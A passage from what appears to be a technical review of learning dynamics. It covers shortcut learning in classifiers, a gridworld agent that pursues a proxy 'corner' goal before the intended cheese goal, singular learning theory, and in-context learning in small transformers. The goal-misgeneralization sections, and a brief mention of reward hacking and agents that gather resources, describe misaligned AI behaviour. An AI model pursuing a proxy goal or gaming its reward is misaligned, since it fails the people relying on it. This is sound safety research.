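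XOR is harder to learn because neither input alone predicts the label. Margalit Glasgow had shown that, without a shortcut, stochastic gradient descent learns XOR from a number of examples proportional to d, up to powers of log d. LaBonte and Muthukumar showed that with a strong enough shortcut, the same amount of training leaves the network relying on the shortcut. As d grows, the network's accuracy tends to 100% on the majority, where the shortcut is right, and to zero on the minority.

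Training goes through three stages. In a very short first stage, each hidden unit's weight on the shortcut takes the same sign as the unit's output weight. The two weights then reinforce each other, and the shortcut weight grows exponentially in the second stage. The XOR weights can also grow exponentially, but their initial push is smaller by a factor of about √d. By the end of this stage, the shortcut determines the network's answer on nearly every input. In the third stage, which takes up most of the run, the shortcut weight grows more slowly, and the network becomes about as confident in its wrong answers on the minority as in its right answers on the majority.

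During the third stage, the shortcut suppresses the learning of XOR in two ways. First, a ReLU unit can learn XOR only because its response bends at zero, since a purely linear unit gets no net gradient toward it. Once the shortcut weight is large, the shortcut alone determines which side of the bend almost every input falls on, so the unit behaves as if it were linear. Second, under the logistic loss, each example changes the weights in proportion to the probability the network assigns to the wrong answer. For majority examples, this probability shrinks exponentially as confidence grows, so they contribute less and less to learning XOR.

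The theorem requires the minority share κ to shrink faster than 1/log d as the number of inputs grows, so that exceptions to the shortcut become vanishingly rare. It also assumes small initial weights, a small learning rate and large batches of fresh examples. It covers training only up to a certain time, so it does not rule out the network learning XOR later.

### How long the intended rule takes to catch up

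If the minority share κ stays fixed, the shortcut weight cannot keep growing because the minority examples push it down. It levels off when the network's confidence in the shortcut matches the shortcut's accuracy, which is 90% for κ = 0.1. The XOR weights can then grow. In simulations with 100 inputs and a large enough minority, some hidden units learned XOR after about 500 steps, while others kept the shortcut.

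LaBonte and Muthukumar have no full proof for this case, but they solved an idealized version with a single hidden unit. Once the shortcut has levelled off, the XOR weight grows exponentially at the rate

2κ(1 − κ) ln((1 − κ)/κ).

The table gives the time at which the intended-rule weight, starting at 0.001, overtakes the shortcut weight. Time is the number of training steps multiplied by the learning rate.

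| Minority share κ | Growth rate of the XOR weight | Time until it overtakes the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.40 | 18 |
| 1% | 0.091 | 84 |
| 0.1% | 0.014 | 570 |

In this idealized version, the delay grows smoothly as exceptions become rarer. Experiments with full networks show a sharper change. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) used parity tasks, which generalize XOR to more inputs, and gave the network a simpler parity as a shortcut. As the shortcut's correlation with the label increased, the time needed to learn the intended parity hardly changed up to a certain value, then rose steeply. Even when the shortcut was right 99% of the time, the network eventually learned the intended rule perfectly. Most units that had learned the shortcut kept it, and other units learned the intended rule.

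One explanation Qiu and colleagues suggest is that the network learns the shortcut faster at first only above a certain correlation. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives such a condition for an idealized network with a separate part for each feature. The shortcut grows faster at the start if its signal strength times its correlation exceeds the signal strength of the intended feature. A shortcut twice as strong as the intended feature therefore has the early advantage once its correlation exceeds 0.5, which means it is right in more than 75% of examples. This condition does not determine which rule the network ends up with.

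Jain, Nobahari and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Motion*, solved the whole course of training for a linear student that sees each example once. In their example, the inputs form two clusters, and one teacher labels both. Because most points in a cluster have the same label, a student that only tells the clusters apart is right 90% of the time. The order parameters are the student's overlaps with the teacher and with the direction that separates the clusters. Their time constants, measured in examples per input dimension, are

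1/(ηΔ) for the teacher and 1/(η(v + Δ)) for the shortcut.

Here η sets the learning rate, Δ is the variance within each cluster and v measures how far apart the clusters are. With η = 0.5, Δ = 0.1 and v = 16, the time constants are 0.12 for the shortcut and 20 for the teacher's rule. For 1,000 inputs, the student turns toward the shortcut within a few hundred examples. It takes tens of thousands to turn toward the teacher, which it eventually does because the teacher's rule scores better. Both changes are smooth exponentials, and no barrier separates the two rules.

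If the clusters have different teachers, the student's bias can switch between them more than once. When both clusters are centred at zero, the student first improves faster on the cluster whose inputs vary more. With a small learning rate, it ends up better on the cluster with the larger product of population share and standard deviation. A test early in training can therefore misidentify the cluster on which the final classifier will perform worse. Jain and colleagues observed similar reversals in small networks trained on images.

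Longer training does not always remove a shortcut's influence either. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) analyzed linear networks in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, where shortcuts arise because some clusters have many more examples than others. These shortcuts correspond to the patterns the network learns fastest, and variation within the clusters lets the shortcuts keep a large influence on the network's output after training.

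### Regularization and network size

Penalties on large weights usually improve performance on new data of the same kind, but they can also increase reliance on a shortcut. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, calculate this effect for linear regression. In their setup, the correct output depends only on the intended features, which are correlated with the shortcut features. To measure reliance on the shortcut, they replace the intended features with unrelated ones, as if pasting a truck onto the blue background of a boat picture, and check how closely the trained model's output still follows the original label.

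Without a penalty and with plenty of data, reliance on the shortcut is close to zero. A penalty favors spreading the weight over correlated features instead of putting it all on one. With one intended feature, one shortcut, a correlation of 0.9 between them and unlimited data, the correct weights are 1 and 0, but a penalty of 0.1 gives 0.73 and 0.23. As the penalty increases, reliance rises smoothly from zero, then eventually falls because a very strong penalty shrinks the whole output. Bombari and Mondelli proved that, under certain conditions on the data, the penalty with the lowest error on data like the training set lies in the range where reliance is still rising. Tuning the penalty on such data therefore leads to some reliance on the shortcut.

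They also examined very wide networks in which only the output weights change during training. Such a network behaves like linear regression with an added penalty, even if the developer sets none. The penalty depends on the hidden units' activation function and is proportional to the number of inputs divided by the number of examples. More data therefore reduces the penalty and the reliance on the spurious feature that it causes.

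Extra layers can have the opposite effect. Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, trained small transformers to tell whether the sum of five numbers is odd or even. As a shortcut, a network could use whether the largest number was odd or even. They counted how many of 30 runs got all 2,048 test examples right when the shortcut was always wrong.

| Share of training examples where the shortcut is right | One layer, one attention head | Two layers, two attention heads |
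|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% of runs | 0% |
| 70% | 7% | 43% |
| 90% | 0% | 77% |

A stronger shortcut trapped the smaller network but helped the larger one. Chou and Hoang suggest that once the network fits the majority examples, they stop affecting its weights, and the exceptions dominate the updates. At the end of training with a 90% shortcut, the average exception affected the weights about 17 times as strongly as the average majority example in the larger network, and about 9 times as strongly in the smaller one. The evidence for this explanation is correlational, and the dependence on depth reversed in one variant of the task. Success was also less stable with stronger weight decay, where 21 of 30 runs found the intended rule but 15 of those later lost it.

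These networks are tiny, but large language models also learn accidental correlations. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) compares Tülu 3 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, all fine-tuned on the same examples. All three learned, for instance, to leave out the usual introductory sentence when a request contained the phrase "Write a Python function". The smallest model followed such correlations most consistently, but the larger ones also followed them.

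### Why more of the same data does not help

If the intended rule scores better in training, as in the XOR task with a fixed minority share, more training can eventually lead the network to it. If the shortcut scores better, more data of the same kind only makes the network more certain to follow it. For a learner that picks whichever of the two rules makes fewer errors on n training examples, Li proved that the probability of picking the shortcut is at least

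1 − exp(−n(ρ − γ)²/8).

With γ = 0.80 and ρ = 0.85, this guarantees a probability of at least 27% for 1,000 examples, 96% for 10,000 and 99.8% for 20,000. Random examples eventually eliminate the intended rule here, whereas in the binary perceptron they eventually eliminate every student except the teacher.

The developers could reverse this outcome by adding examples from a source where the shortcut's correlation with the label is lower. If that correlation is −0.5, the average ρ falls below 0.80 once the added examples make up more than 3.7% of the training set, and the classifier returns to the intended rule. If the correlation is zero, they must make up more than 5.9%. Retraining on the new mixture is enough because this model has only one minimum. In a model with separate minima, the network could remain stuck in the old one.

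Zhang and colleagues tested the same idea on image classifiers that had come to rely on an artificial patch. Adding examples that targeted this error reduced it more than adding the same amount of general data, with no evident harm to correct answers. The researchers knew which examples to add because they had planted the patch themselves and had the right answers. Their method does not find shortcuts that nobody has thought of.

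## A reinforcement learning agent that learns a proxy goal before the true one

An agent that has learned a proxy goal acts on it, rather than just giving wrong answers like a classifier that relies on a shortcut. In one simple case, researchers have observed an agent switch from a proxy goal to the intended one and derived a formula for when such a switch should happen. The agent is a simulated mouse that earns reward for finding cheese, which is often in the top-left corner of its grid. The mouse first learns to head for the corner. Later in training, it abruptly switches to heading for the cheese wherever it is.

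The formula comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that the mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed over more than two decades. The theory describes models, such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings give the same predictions.

### How complexity enters the free energy

Singular learning theory deals with Bayesian learning, which assigns a probability to every setting w of the weights instead of choosing one. It multiplies each setting's prior probability by exp(−nL(w)), where L(w) is the average loss on the n examples seen so far, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. This gives the posterior distribution. Apart from the prior, this is the formula for thermal equilibrium at temperature 1, with the total loss nL(w) as the energy.

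To compare two solutions, we need the total posterior probability of the settings around each one. Settings whose loss exceeds the solution's loss L by much more than 1/n hardly count, because the exponential makes their probability tiny. The total is therefore roughly exp(−nL) times the volume of settings whose excess loss is below 1/n. Around any solution, the volume of settings with excess loss below ε shrinks approximately as ε^λ when ε goes to zero. The exponent λ is the **local learning coefficient**. Putting ε = 1/n makes the volume n^(−λ), and minus the logarithm of the total is the free energy:

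F = nL + λ log n

where log is the natural logarithm. Watanabe proved this formula, with smaller correction terms, for singular models.

The coefficient λ measures how precisely the weights must be set. A weight adds ½ to λ if the loss rises with the square of its deviation, ¼ if the loss rises with the fourth power, and nothing if changing the weight doesn't affect the loss. A solution with a low λ is simple in the sense that a large region of weight settings does almost equally well.

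The penalty for errors, nL, grows in proportion to the amount of data, while the penalty for rarity, λ log n, grows only logarithmically. A simple, less accurate solution can therefore have the lower free energy at first, but a complex, more accurate one has the lower free energy once there is enough data. When the posterior jumps from one solution to the other, the change is called a **Bayesian transition**. It doesn't require a thermodynamic limit, since the network stays the same size as the data grows. The transition is not perfectly sharp, although the odds between the two solutions depend exponentially on the difference in F.

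Watanabe's formula doesn't directly apply to dynamical transitions, the sudden changes within a single run of ordinary training.

### A test in a small autoencoder

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau et al., 2023) compares the two kinds of transition in an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. The network has two hidden units and six inputs, only one of which is nonzero in any example. Each input has two weights, which define an arrow in a plane. In the most important solutions, the tips of the arrows form regular polygons. A pentagon represents five of the inputs and neglects the sixth, while a hexagon represents all six.

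The pentagon has a loss of 0.0687 and a λ of 7. The hexagon has a lower loss, 0.0482, but its λ is 8.5 because it has to fix three more numbers, two weights and a bias, each of which adds ½. Chen and colleagues also included a constant for the prior, which penalizes large weights and adds 2.75 to the hexagon's relative cost. The two free energies are equal when

0.02055 n = 1.5 log n + 2.75

which gives n ≈ 601. When the researchers drew random samples from the posterior for datasets of different sizes, the hexagon took over between 600 and 700 examples. If only these two shapes competed, the formula would have the hexagon's share of the posterior rise from 10% to 90% over about 240 examples. Without the constant, it would put the threshold at 445, so terms that the basic formula omits can matter a good deal at this scale.

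Gradient descent also moved between polygons. The loss stayed on plateaus and then dropped suddenly, and the estimated λ rose at each drop, a pattern the researchers call "opposing staircases". But fewer than a third of the 30 runs had any transition, even though the researchers started them near a poor solution to make transitions easier to see. Gradient descent never moved from pentagon to hexagon, the transition that both theory and sampling show for the posterior.

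Chen and colleagues proposed the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which holds that each dynamical transition in training has a corresponding Bayesian transition between the same two solutions. But a Bayesian transition may not appear in training, for example because a high barrier separates the solutions. Their analysis supported the hypothesis for most of the transitions they saw and was inconclusive for two. The hypothesis does not predict when a dynamical transition will occur.

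### From loss to regret

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extended the theory to reinforcement learning. This was difficult because a reinforcement learner receives rewards instead of correct answers, and because its data depend on its own behaviour, since it only sees the consequences of actions that it or a similar agent has taken.

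Elliott and colleagues handled rewards by replacing the loss with the regret G, which is how much less reward a policy (the agent's rule for choosing actions) gets than the best possible policy. The regret of a single episode is the best average reward achievable from its starting position minus the reward the agent got.

Episodes produced by an earlier version of the agent were weighted so that they could be used to judge a new policy. Each episode's weight is the probability that the new policy would produce it divided by the probability that the earlier version would, so an episode that the new policy is twice as likely to produce counts double. The environment's own probabilities cancel out of this ratio, so calculating it requires only the probabilities that the two policies assign to the actions taken. The weighted average over n episodes is an unbiased estimate of the new policy's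 regret.

Elliott and colleagues proved that, with these changes, the free energy still has the form nG + λ log n plus smaller terms. The coefficient λ now describes how fast the volume of policies with nearly the same regret shrinks.

Consider a simple policy with regret G₁ and coefficient λ₁, and a more complex one with a lower regret G₂ and a higher coefficient λ₂. Write δG = G₁ − G₂ for the regret gap and δλ = λ₂ − λ₁ for the difference in complexity. Then

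F₁ − F₂ = n δG − δλ log n.

The simple policy has the lower free energy as long as this difference is negative. The posterior switches to the complex policy at the critical number of episodes n*, where the difference is zero:

n*/log n* = δλ/δG.

For example, let λ₁ = 28 and λ₂ = 126, two values Elliott and colleagues measured in the mouse. If the simple policy loses 0.05 more reward per episode, δλ/δG is about 1,960 and n* is about 19,300 episodes. If the difference is only 0.01, n* is about 114,000. These counts are for an idealized Bayesian learner, and nobody has established how they correspond to steps of ordinary training.

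The formula also shows why rare exceptions matter. Suppose that a proxy policy loses an average reward c in each distinguishing situation and nothing elsewhere. If such situations make up a share q of training, the regret gap is qc, and

n*/log n* = δλ/(qc).

Halving q slightly more than doubles the number of episodes needed. If q is zero, there is no regret gap, so the simpler proxy keeps its advantage of δλ log n, which grows with more data.

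### Up or left, then the corner, then the cheese

Elliott and colleagues tested the theory in an 11 × 11 grid of empty cells surrounded by walls. The mouse can move up, down, left or right. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, multiplied by a discount factor γ for each step after the first, so a shorter path earns more. In a fraction q of episodes, the cheese is in a random cell, and in the rest it is in the top-left corner. (The random cell is also the corner less than 1% of the time.) The mouse's policy is a convolutional network that takes the whole grid as input. They trained it with REINFORCE, a basic method that makes actions more probable in proportion to the reward that follows them. There are only 14,520 combinations of mouse and cheese positions, so they could calculate the regret exactly.

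Training moved through distinct stages with fast changes between them. The table covers runs with q = 0.6 and γ = 0.98, which the researchers chose because these values gave the largest share of runs with two transitions. The λ values are averages over 25 random seeds. The regrets follow from the rules of the grid, assuming the mouse carries out each strategy perfectly.

| Stage | What the mouse does | Estimated λ (standard deviation) | Regret |
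|---|---|---|---|
| Up-or-left | Moves up or left at random, wherever it and the cheese are | 28 (6) | 0.51 |
| Corner | Goes to the top-left corner, by way of the cheese if it is on a shortest path | 126 (47) | 0.37 |
| Cheese | Goes straight to the cheese | 329 (85) | 0 |

As predicted, regret fell and λ rose at each change. To estimate λ, the researchers let random noise move the weights near their trained values and measured the average rise in regret. The estimates do not simply track the size of the weights, which grew steadily, without steps. During the cheese stage, λ slowly declined again while the behaviour stayed the same, so the network's representation of the policy apparently became simpler. Some transitions to the cheese stage were visible in λ even when the researchers estimated it only from episodes with the cheese in the corner, which has encouraged interest in λ as a monitoring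 tool.

In the corner stage, the mouse has a proxy goal. It navigates competently, but if the cheese is below it or to its right, it goes to the corner and stays there. This stage appeared even though the cheese was in a random place in 60% of episodes, so evidence against the proxy was common. In the run that Elliott and colleagues describe in detail, a developer who stopped training after 2,000 steps would have had a corner-seeking mouse.

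Not every run had all the stages. With γ = 0.99 and q = 0.6 or 0.7, the mouse went directly from moving up or left to seeking the cheese. With γ = 0.98 and q = 0.7, only some runs skipped the corner stage.

Elliott and colleagues also fitted a formula for the time of the first change, from up-or-left to corner, using runs with different values of q and γ:

training steps ≈ −180 + 688 q + 15.1/(1 − γ).

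The three-parameter fit accounts for 99.3% of the variance, and its largest error is about 9%. These figures describe the runs used for the fit and don't show how well it would predict new ones. The fit also leaves out the most important change here, the shift in the agent's goal from the corner to the cheese.

### Where the formula and the runs disagree

The opposing staircases match the theory's qualitative prediction. The critical number n* gives more specific predictions, which can be roughly checked using the published λ values.

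The basic formula predicts that the posterior should skip the corner stage and go straight from up-or-left to cheese. For a middle solution to have the lowest free energy at any point, the change to it must bring a larger share of the total fall in regret than of the total rise in λ. Chen and colleagues derived an equivalent condition for any sequence of Bayesian transitions. In the table, the change to the corner stage brings 27% of the fall in regret but 33% of the rise in λ. Random variation between runs is unlikely to explain this result, because Elliott and colleagues found that the ratio of the change in λ to the change in regret differed significantly between the two transitions. The omitted constants or a systematic error in the estimates of λ could explain it.

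The timing does not match either. With the numbers in the table, the direct jump would come after about 5,000 episodes. But according to the fitted formula, the mouse leaves the up-or-left stage only after about 990 training steps of 9,600 episodes each, or about 9.5 million episodes.

A conversion factor between Bayesian episodes and training episodes could correct the timing, but it would not explain the effect of q. Moving up or left at random earns less reward than corner-seeking, and the difference is larger when the cheese is in a random place than when it is in the corner. Raising q therefore widens the regret gap between these two stages and, if λ stays the same, should make the first change happen earlier. In the fitted formula, however, raising q from 0.4 to 0.7 delays the change by about 200 steps. The effect of γ has the expected sign, because a value closer to 1 reduces the reward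 lost to delay, which narrows the gap and postpones the change.

These disagreements may arise because the theorem compares local minima of the regret, and the early stages may not be local minima. A corner-seeking mouse with cheese immediately to its right could lower its regret by stepping right slightly more often, so its policy is not at a local minimum. But it hardly ever takes that step, so training has few chances to reinforce it, and the regret could plateau anyway. This plateau would resemble that of the committee machine under online training, where the escape time depends on a growth rate and not on a crossing of free energies.

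### How rare the exceptions can be

The mouse and its grid simplify an environment from *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025). Abdel Sadek and colleagues asked how many distinguishing situations training must contain to prevent goal misgeneralization, the failure that Langosco and colleagues had demonstrated with the coin game.

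If too few training situations distinguish the proxy goal from the intended one, an agent can finish training while still pursuing the proxy. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that a share q of training situations distinguish the two goals, and that training stops at some policy whose average reward is within ε of the best possible. If q is no larger than ε, at least one such policy pursues the proxy perfectly. It earns the full intended reward in ordinary situations and loses at most 1 in distinguishing ones, so its average loss is at most q. The loss can be far larger in deployment. With q = ε = 1%, a policy that loses more than half the available reward in every distinguishing situation can still come within ε of the best possible average in training, but it will lose more than half of all reward if deployment consists only of such situations.

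The theorem shows only that training may end with a policy that pursues the proxy goal. Unlike the free-energy argument, it does not predict which of the nearly optimal policies training tends to find.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested what training finds by varying q from 0.001% to 10% in three kinds of maze. For comparison, they also trained on only ordinary mazes and on only distinguishing ones. In the first kind, the cheese is usually in the corner. In the second, it is usually on a dish, and the proxy is to go to the dish. In the third, the mouse needs keys to open chests, and there are usually few keys and many chests. The proxy is to collect keys for their own sake, which wastes time when keys are plentiful. They trained with PPO, a widely used algorithm that is related to REINFORCE but more elaborate.

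With ordinary training on a fixed mixture of mazes, the agents pursued the proxy when q was below about 10% in the corner and key mazes, and below about 1% in the dish maze. Langosco and colleagues had found that 2% was enough to prevent this in the coin game. The threshold evidently varies between environments. In the dish maze, it also depended on how prominent the proxy was in the input. The main experiments encoded the dish's position six times and the cheese's once. With each encoded once, agents were fairly robust even at small q.

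More training helped at q = 0.1% in the dish maze, where agents that still went for the dish after 200 million environment steps gradually stopped doing so. At lower values of q, even 1.5 billion steps did not fix the problem. The improvement is consistent with both theories, since n* is finite for every positive q and longer training should also bring the policy closer to the optimum.

The agents may not switch from one goal to another as q rises. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested some of their corner-maze agents on 122 versions of the same maze that differed only in where the cheese was. As q increased, the agents found the cheese in a larger share of positions, though some still failed in certain positions. Agents near the threshold thus went for the cheese in some places and not in others. Average reward can rise steeply even when agents behave in this mixed way, so these thresholds alone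 are not evidence of a first-order transition.

The training method also affects how long the proxy lasts. The REINFORCE mouse in the detailed run was still seeking the corner at 2,000 training steps (1.2 billion environment steps), even with the cheese in a random place 60% of the time. The PPO agents learned to seek the cheese in 200 million environment steps, with the cheese placed randomly only about 10% of the time. This is not a controlled comparison, because the setups also differ in other ways, including walls inside the maze and the discount factor. The free-energy formula has no term for the training algorithm, and any theory of when real agents change goals will probably need one.

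### Training where the regret is highest

If rare situations are the problem, training can concentrate on them, but developers may not know the proxy goal and so cannot pick out the situations that expose it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used regret to find them. A mouse that ignores the cheese does badly in mazes where a better policy would do well, so its regret there is high.

In the ideal version, called minimax regret, an adversary picks the mazes on which the current policy has the highest regret, and training minimizes that worst case. In principle, a policy that can see which maze it is in can be optimal in every one, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of this ideal has regret of at most ε on any mixture of mazes, including the one it meets in deployment, regardless of the original share q.

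Training against the lowest reward instead of the highest regret would not work, because the adversary can choose mazes that are impossible to solve. When the researchers tried this in the corner maze, about 80% of the mazes in the adversary's collection were unsolvable for most values of q, and the agents failed to learn even ordinary mazes.

Practical methods only approximate the ideal. One method keeps the mazes with the highest regret found so far and trains on those. A more flexible method also randomly edits these mazes to produce similar ones. In the corner maze, all the regret-based methods prevented goal misgeneralization at q = 1%, but ordinary training did not. The editing method, when given the exact regret, was robust in all three environments at every positive q tested, down to 0.001%.

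In most tasks, however, nobody can compute the exact regret, because that requires knowing the best achievable reward. The usual estimate replaces it with the highest reward the agent has ever achieved in that maze. In the key maze, agents rarely collected many chests by chance where chests were scarce, so the estimate missed much of the regret, and the editing method did worse than ordinary training. The adversary also cannot choose situations it cannot produce. At q = 0, the agents recovered only when the random edits could move the cheese out of the corner. Finally, the guarantee assumes that the reward is correct in the rare situations, where developers have had the least opportunity to check it.

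### When a simpler policy with the wrong goal wins

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, used the free-energy formula to argue that specifying the right objective is not enough for alignment. Even if the loss correctly expresses what the designers want, a simple solution with the wrong goal can have a lower free energy than a complex solution with the right one. Elliott and colleagues carried this argument over to reinforcement learning. They point out that theoretical guarantees of alignment, where any exist, assume that training gets close enough to an optimal policy. By their formula, the posterior can favour a misaligned policy whenever

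δλ > (n/log n) δG

so more computing power narrows the range of wrong goals that can win but does not eliminate it. They suggest that the same reasoning applies to reward hacking, and perhaps to agents that gather resources in every environment because this is simpler than a separate strategy for each. They offer no experiments on either.

The argument depends on the wrong goal being simpler, which the theory doesn't guarantee. In the gridworld, the corner policy was simpler, with less than half the λ of the cheese policy. When the intended goal is simpler, the same preference for simplicity helps alignment. We can't generally tell in advance which case applies. Elliott and colleagues could measure λ for the cheese policy only because their networks had already learned it, and a developer whose agent is still pursuing the proxy has no such network to measure.

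The theorem has two conditions. The first is that no episode can earn more than the best average reward from its starting position. This holds if the environment is deterministic and the network can represent an optimal policy, as in the gridworld. It generally fails in environments with randomness, because a lucky episode can beat the best average. Elliott and colleagues say that extending the theorem further will require new techniques.

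The second condition limits the noise in the regret estimates. Near a given solution, the variance of the estimated difference in regret must shrink at least as fast as the difference itself. The first condition guarantees this for optimal policies, but for suboptimal ones it has to be checked case by case. The suboptimal policies include those the alignment argument is about, which pursue a proxy goal at the expense of reward.

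The theory's largest gap is the link between the posterior and gradient descent. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues hypothesize that the solutions gradient descent favours at a given step are those the posterior favours at some n that grows with training. Elliott and colleagues call the precise relationship an open problem. In the autoencoder, gradient descent never made the Bayesian transition that the theory predicted best. In the gridworld, training did move from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret, but it passed through a corner-seeking stage that the basic formula predicted it would skip. The theory gives a sound reason why an idealized learner can keep a simple proxy goal despite evidence against it, but it cannot yet predict when an agent in training will abandon one.

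## Small transformers that switch between memorizing and generalizing

A language model that reads a few English words with their Italian translations can often translate the next word, although its weights do not change while it reads. This ability to learn a task from examples in the input is called **in-context learning**. The network may recognize which of its training tasks the examples come from, or it may apply a general method that also works on new tasks. Small transformers can switch between these two strategies, either as the number of training tasks grows or during a single training run.

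### Two ways to solve a regression task

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) studied the switch between memorizing and generalizing in transformers trained on linear regression, in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. Each task is a vector w of eight numbers, and the answer y for an input x is w·x plus noise of variance σ². Before training, the researchers drew a pool of M tasks from a normal distribution. Each training sequence used one task from the pool and contained 16 new inputs with their answers. The transformer had to predict each answer from its input and the earlier pairs in the sequence.

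Because the inputs are always new, the network cannot memorize individual examples, but it can memorize the M tasks. A perfect memorizer estimates the current task as a weighted average of the pool:

w_mem = Σᵢ pᵢwᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−Σⱼ (yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)² / 2σ²)

where j runs over the pairs seen so far. Tasks that fit these pairs badly get almost no weight. A perfect generalizer assumes that the task could be any vector from the normal distribution, which leads to ridge regression:

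w_gen = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

Here the rows of X are the inputs seen so far, y lists their answers and I is the identity matrix. The pool does not appear in this formula.

Suppose the task is one-dimensional, the pool contains only the slopes −1 and +1, and σ² is 0.25. If the true slope is 1, the single example x = 1, y = 1 gives a memorizing estimate of almost exactly 1 and a ridge estimate of 0.8. If the true slope is 0.5, which is not in the pool, the example x = 1, y = 0.5 gives a memorizing estimate of 0.96 and a ridge estimate of 0.4. Ten such examples bring the ridge estimate to 0.49 but move the memorizing estimate further from the true slope, to 1.00.

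For any finite pool of training tasks, the memorizing predictor has the lowest possible average loss on those tasks, so ideal training would always produce it. The transformers matched it only for pools of up to about 64 tasks. With larger pools, they did much better on new tasks than the memorizing predictor, and their error gradually approached that of ridge regression.

Raventós and colleagues found a threshold when they trained on more sequences without adding tasks. It lay between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ (16,384 and 32,768) tasks. With fewer tasks, the extra data moved the transformer toward memorizing, and with more tasks it moved the transformer toward ridge regression, even though memorizing would have lowered the training loss. The shift from memorizing to ridge regression as tasks are added therefore becomes steeper with more data, and the researchers infer that it would become a sharp phase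 transition with infinitely many sequences per task.

In a smaller transformer, the threshold was between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks, and training four times as long did not move it. Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold in the larger network, while extra layers raised it in the smaller one. The threshold also rose roughly in proportion to task dimension, to about 2¹⁵ tasks for 16 dimensions and 2¹⁶ for 32.

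### A solvable version with linear attention

Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, calculated how task diversity affects a single attention layer without the softmax. In their thermodynamic limit, the task dimension d goes to infinity. The context length and the number of tasks M grow in proportion to d, because it takes about d examples to determine one task and about d tasks to show how tasks are distributed. The number of training sequences grows in proportion to d², because the layer has about d² weights.

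The order parameter is the gap between the error on new tasks and the error on training tasks. Ridge regression has no gap, because it treats both alike. If contexts are very long, training sequences are plentiful and the answers contain no noise, the formula for the trained layer reduces to

gap = 1 − M/d for M < d, and 0 for M > d.

With 50 tasks in 100 dimensions, the gap is half the variance of the answers, because the task vectors span only 50 dimensions and the layer learns to ignore the other 50. On average, half of a new task's squared length lies in the ignored dimensions. Noise makes the gap larger but leaves the threshold at M = d.

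This transition is continuous because the gap shrinks steadily to zero and only its slope changes abruptly. That change is sharp only in the limit of long contexts and plentiful data. Otherwise the curve is smooth, and for large pools the gap is proportional to d/M, so doubling the number of tasks halves it. The theory also predicts a sharper effect unrelated to task diversity. The error on both old and new tasks diverges when the number of training sequences equals d² and large weights are not penalized. Lu and colleagues do not expect this peak when every update uses fresh data, as is nearly the case for large language models.

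Parts of the derivation are not rigorous, but simulations with about 100 dimensions agree with it. Full transformers with softmax attention behaved similarly. Their gaps in 20, 40 and 80 dimensions nearly coincided when plotted against M/d, and approached zero somewhat below M = d. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) applies the replica method to a related problem and again finds that the gap narrows as the pool grows. As it narrows, a learner with fixed features gets better on new tasks but worse on the training tasks, while a learner that can change its features mainly just gets better on new tasks.

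In both the linear theory and the experiments of Raventós and colleagues, the threshold grows in proportion to the dimension, but its size differs. The theory puts it at one task per dimension, while their larger transformer needed more than 2,000 tasks per dimension. The two thresholds are defined differently, and the networks have different abilities. Linear attention can only pick out directions, but a deep softmax transformer can learn to recognize thousands of separate tasks, and does so if this improves its predictions on the training data enough.

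### A general strategy that fades

A transformer can also change strategy while its pool of tasks stays the same. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers on the eight-dimensional regression problem for 150,000 steps. With pools of 16 to 128 tasks, the error on new tasks first fell toward that of ridge regression, then rose again as the network began memorizing. Madhur Panwar and colleagues had earlier noticed this effect, which is the reverse of grokking.

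| Tasks in the pool | Step with the lowest error on new tasks | Strategy at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,570 | Memorizing |
| 64 | 9,200 | Memorizing |
| 128 | 14,700 | Memorizing |
| 256 | 29,700 | Between the two |
| 1,024 | 145,300 | Ridge regression |

With 64 training tasks, the network performed best on new tasks 6% of the way through the run. A developer who looked only at performance on the training tasks would have had no reason to stop there, because memorizing improves that performance. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) derives the same pattern for a simplified network, in which the training loss falls steadily whatever the number of tasks, but the test loss rises during training when there are few tasks.

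Carroll and colleagues explain the detour through ridge regression with the free-energy formula, which favours simple solutions while data are scarce. With very few tasks, memorizing is both simpler and more accurate than ridge regression, so training should go straight to it. With more tasks, memorizing becomes more complex and its advantage in accuracy shrinks, so training should reach ridge regression first and stay there longer as the number of tasks grows.

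Their measurements partly support this account. The local learning coefficient λ of the memorizing networks rose with the number of tasks and exceeded that of the ridge networks from about the pool size where the detour began. But it stopped rising above 32 tasks, perhaps because these networks had memorized their tasks only approximately. During training, λ jumped near the turning point for some pool sizes but showed no clear sign of the change for others.

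The formula also predicts that networks will eventually memorize any finite pool of tasks, because memorizing always has the lower loss. But networks trained on 362 or more tasks reached ridge regression and stayed there until training ended. Carroll and colleagues consider several explanations, including too little capacity to store the tasks, too little training, and networks losing their ability to change late in training, but they leave the question open.

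*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) derives a similar sequence in a solvable model of documents generated from hidden topics. Above a certain number of topics, the in-context solution appears first and lasts longer the more topics there are. A solution specialized to the training topics then replaces it.

### Predicting which strategy will dominate

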